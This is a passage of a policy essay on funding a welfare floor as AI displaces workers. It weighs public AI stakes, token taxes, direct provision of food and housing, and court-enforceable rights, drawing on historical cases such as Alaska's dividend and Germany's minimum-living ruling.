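A country could build a similar fund from shares in AI companies. On 18 June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a 50 per cent stake in the largest ones. Companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would make a one-time transfer of shares, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and plans to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent return.

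The Trump administration has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion. According to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that OpenAI and other leading AI companies each give a 5 per cent stake to a fund for the government and citizens. The table applies Sanders's 5 per cent return to each stake, for a population of 340 million.

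| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of one company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $9 |
| 5% of the same company | $150 billion | $22 |
| Half of the largest AI companies, by Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Enough to pay everyone the poverty line | $109 trillion | $16,000 |

Even Sanders's fund would pay only about a sixteenth of the poverty line. The 5 per cent is also optimistic for companies that reinvest what they earn, since the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. But a fund like this would grow when people needed it most. If AI replaced so many workers that these companies became ten times as valuable, the yearly payment would be about $10,300.

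The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The president would also have to sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warns that companies or their shareholders might then challenge it as unconstitutional. Sanders told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the idea.

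OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes, among other policies, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy on every citizen's behalf. OpenAI also admits in the paper, as The Decoder reports, that the gains may concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that the company might offer a stake to befriend President Trump or win government contracts. Whatever the motive, a company that gives voluntarily can choose how much to give and on what terms.

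A public stake could also weaken the government as a regulator. Axios points out that Washington would gain financially from helping these companies grow, much as Fiji's government did from sugar. Under Sanders's bill, an independent seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block harmful decisions. But the president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, so its independence would depend on whom they chose.

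The government could instead give the shares to individuals. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials discussed putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the government created for children in 2025. If every American owned an equal part of the $7 trillion, each would have about $20,600 in shares. The expected income would match the public fund's, but Congress would find it much harder to cut, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

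A different weakness of individual ownership is that hungry people may sell what they own. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs quickly for very little, and a few buyers gained control of valuable businesses. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the owners would then depend on whoever could change it.

### Taxes on compute or AI use

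A government could tax AI use without owning anything. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies already count to bill customers. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. Each country would tax the tokens used there, so a country without its own AI companies could still collect revenue. A related proposal would tax the number of computing operations.

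The need for something like this follows from a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

*α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit falls from 46 per cent of output when *α* is 40 per cent to less than 10 per cent when *α* is 90 per cent. Taxes on wages couldn't pay for a floor in an economy without labour.

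Suppose Americans spend $1 trillion a year on AI services. A 10 per cent tax on all of it would raise $100 billion, or about $290 per person. Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else, to avoid discouraging investment. If consumers accounted for a fifth of the spending, the tax would then raise only about $60 per person. A general sales tax could cover goods that businesses make with AI, and might well be the more important source of money.

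Cloud companies, which run AI models on their own computers, would enforce the tax by checking the token counts. If they could not verify the counts, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's workings. The standard rate is a useful safeguard because a company could not escape the tax by keeping poor records. But some cloud companies also sell their own AI, so they would be checking themselves. Mauritius had a similar problem when planters appointed the estate doctors. People could also avoid the cloud companies by running AI models on their own machines.

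A national legislature could pass such a tax, though a country that relied on foreign AI might face pressure from the supplying country's government. In 2026 the token tax was a research proposal. Some AI companies have accepted the general idea of paying more tax. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on corporate income, large capital gains or lasting profits from AI. Neither statement commits anyone to support a particular bill.

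### Food, housing and care

Cash protects people only while it covers what they need. Suppose someone receives $16,000 a year and spends $9,600 on rent and $3,600 on food, leaving $2,800 for everything else. If competition for land raises both prices by half, rent and food cost $19,800, which is $3,800 more than the person receives. In 2011 Iran began paying families a sum equal to 29 per cent of the median income, but inflation soon eroded the payments' real value (Berman, 2018).

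When a government provides a home and food directly, it bears the price rise itself. It can also give more to people who need more. For someone who needs two hours of help a day, that help costs $18,250 a year at $25 an hour, which is more than the entire poverty-line payment. If a machine could do the work well for $5 an hour, it would cost $3,650.

Direct provision is risky because the provider decides what is good enough. A recipient can see at once that a cash payment is short, but poor food or neglectful care is harder to prove, as sick people found when they complained to the protectors of slaves. Direct provision therefore needs inspectors who answer to someone other than the provider, published figures on outcomes such as deaths and evictions, and a safe way to complain. Automatic penalties would also help, such as a fine for each week a home goes without heat. A secure tenancy would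 at least give recipients a legal right to stay in their homes.

National and local governments would both have to agree, because new homes need approval. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders bill would also fund housing and other public needs. OpenAI has proposed safety-net programmes that respond quickly to disruption, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Congress moved the other way in July 2025, when it told states to require many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Such a condition would become harder to justify if machines were taking the jobs.

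### Rights that courts can enforce

An enforceable right to the formula dividend would have been worth about $2,700 to each recipient in Alaska in 2026. Creating that right would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. An ordinary law would not be enough, because the Alaska Supreme Court held in *State v. The Alaska Legislative Council* that the legislature must approve spending every year, so the legislature could not commit money even to schools a year ahead.

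Germany's constitutional court has gone much further. In 2010 it ruled that human dignity gives everyone a right to a minimum standard of living, and ordered parliament to recalculate benefits. In 2019 it capped most benefit cuts for breaking job-seeking rules at 30 per cent. A single adult received €563 a month plus housing costs in 2025, so the most they could lose under that cap was about €169 a month. The court let officials stop payments to someone who refused a suitable job that was actually on offer, but an economy without labour would have few such jobs. The judges do not depend on the welfare budget, people can bring cases themselves, and the government has generally complied.

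South Africa's constitution includes a right to housing, but the state only has to achieve it gradually, within its available resources. In 2000 the country's Constitutional Court ruled for Irene Grootboom and hundreds of others who were living in makeshift shelters on a sports field. The court found that the government had wrongly failed to plan for people in desperate need, but did not order the government to give any of them a house by a certain date. Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

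### Would abundance make a floor cheap?

The most hopeful reply to this arithmetic is that AI could make the cost trivial. If American output were ten times as large and prices stayed the same, the $5.4 trillion needed to pay everyone a poverty-line income would fall from about 17 per cent of output to less than 2 per cent, which even fairly selfish owners might agree to pay.

Jackson and Kanik show that the cost of transfers depends on their aim. The example below uses invented figures for two equal groups whose members each earned 100 before AI. AI replaces one group, and a tax on the other pays for the transfers.

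| Stage | Earnings of replaced workers | Earnings of others | Tax to keep replaced workers at 100 | Tax to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 120 | 8% | 13% |
| Middle | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| Late | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

Keeping replaced workers at their old standard of living is hardest midway through the transition, when they have lost much of their pay but the gains are still modest. After that it gets cheaper. Sharing the gains equally, however, keeps getting more expensive because the gap between the two groups' earnings widens. Jackson and Kanik also find that if a single company controls AI, a tax on its profits is not enough by itself in the early years. Large gains could therefore come too late to help the first people who lost their wages.

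The history of Britain's state pension gives the optimists some support. When it began in 1909, it paid at most five shillings a week, worth less than £40 today, and only from the age of seventy. The full new state pension in 2026 is about £241 a week, and people can claim it from their mid-sixties. The country could afford more as it grew richer, and voters demanded more.

But owners and governments have often failed to provide care even when it would have cost them little. Jamaican owners drove out old people who cost little to feed, and Equatorial Guinea's rulers neglected public health despite their oil money. Alaska's fund earned a record $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, yet that October's dividend was little more than a third of the $3,284 paid in 2022, and it bought only about a third as much as the first dividend had.

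Alaskans got public services in return, while the old people whom Jamaican owners turned out got nothing. In each case, though, the people with the money had other uses for it. Wealth alone would not remove rival uses, because rich governments and companies might still compete for military power or influence. Drago and Laine make this point in The Intelligence Curse. They accept that abundance could leave people materially comfortable, but doubt the stability of "any arrangement where you have no power".

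### What could people still withhold?

India and China could stop the supply of workers to the plantations, and the workers themselves could strike or revolt. But withholding labour would put little pressure on owners who no longer needed it.

People could still use their votes to defend a welfare floor. Voting has protected pensioners, who cannot strike, and an equal payment to everyone, like Alaska's dividend, gives a large group a reason to defend it. But Alaska also shows that voters can agree they want a dividend and still disagree about which services to cut or taxes to raise to pay for it. Voting also helps only if the people elected can control those who hold the money and machines.

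Property rights and courts change more slowly than budgets, so they offer some protection when an election goes badly. But the same rules that would make it hard for Congress to take back a citizen's AI shares would also help the companies that own the machines resist handing over shares in the first place. Courts also rely on officials to obey them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Settlers wanted that land but not the people living on it. Georgia ignored the ruling, the federal government went ahead with removing the Cherokee, and thousands of them died.

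Control over land, energy and chips is the closest substitute for control over the supply of workers. AI needs data centres and electricity, and residents have already blocked or delayed some projects by complaining to local officials. A town could demand a lasting share of a data centre's income before approving it. Few countries make advanced chips, so their governments could also block sales to a buyer who broke an agreement. But companies can build in another town, and most people have no say over chip exports. India's decision in 1917 was also made by a government, and Indians had to campaign for years to win it.

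Rulers have usually needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not fire. The Communist government fell within weeks. Weapons affect how many soldiers and officials a ruler needs. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world, where scarce bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power then spread more widely and inequality fell. Machines that could fight and police without people would tend to concentrate power and increase inequality. Laws that require a person to authorise the use of force might preserve some of the protection that comes from people being able to refuse orders, provided that those who authorise it were free to refuse.

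In late 2026, most people can still withhold their work, and governments still need their taxes. Irwin and colleagues therefore argue that countries should adopt taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Acting early would be wise, but Alaska's experience shows that the legal form of the promise matters too. The dividend formula was an ordinary law, and later politicians overrode it. The fund's principal has lasted since 1976 because nobody can spend it without the voters' consent. But the legislature can still let inflation reduce its value, and in the 2026 financial year it did not approve the $1.5 billion transfer that would have prevented this.
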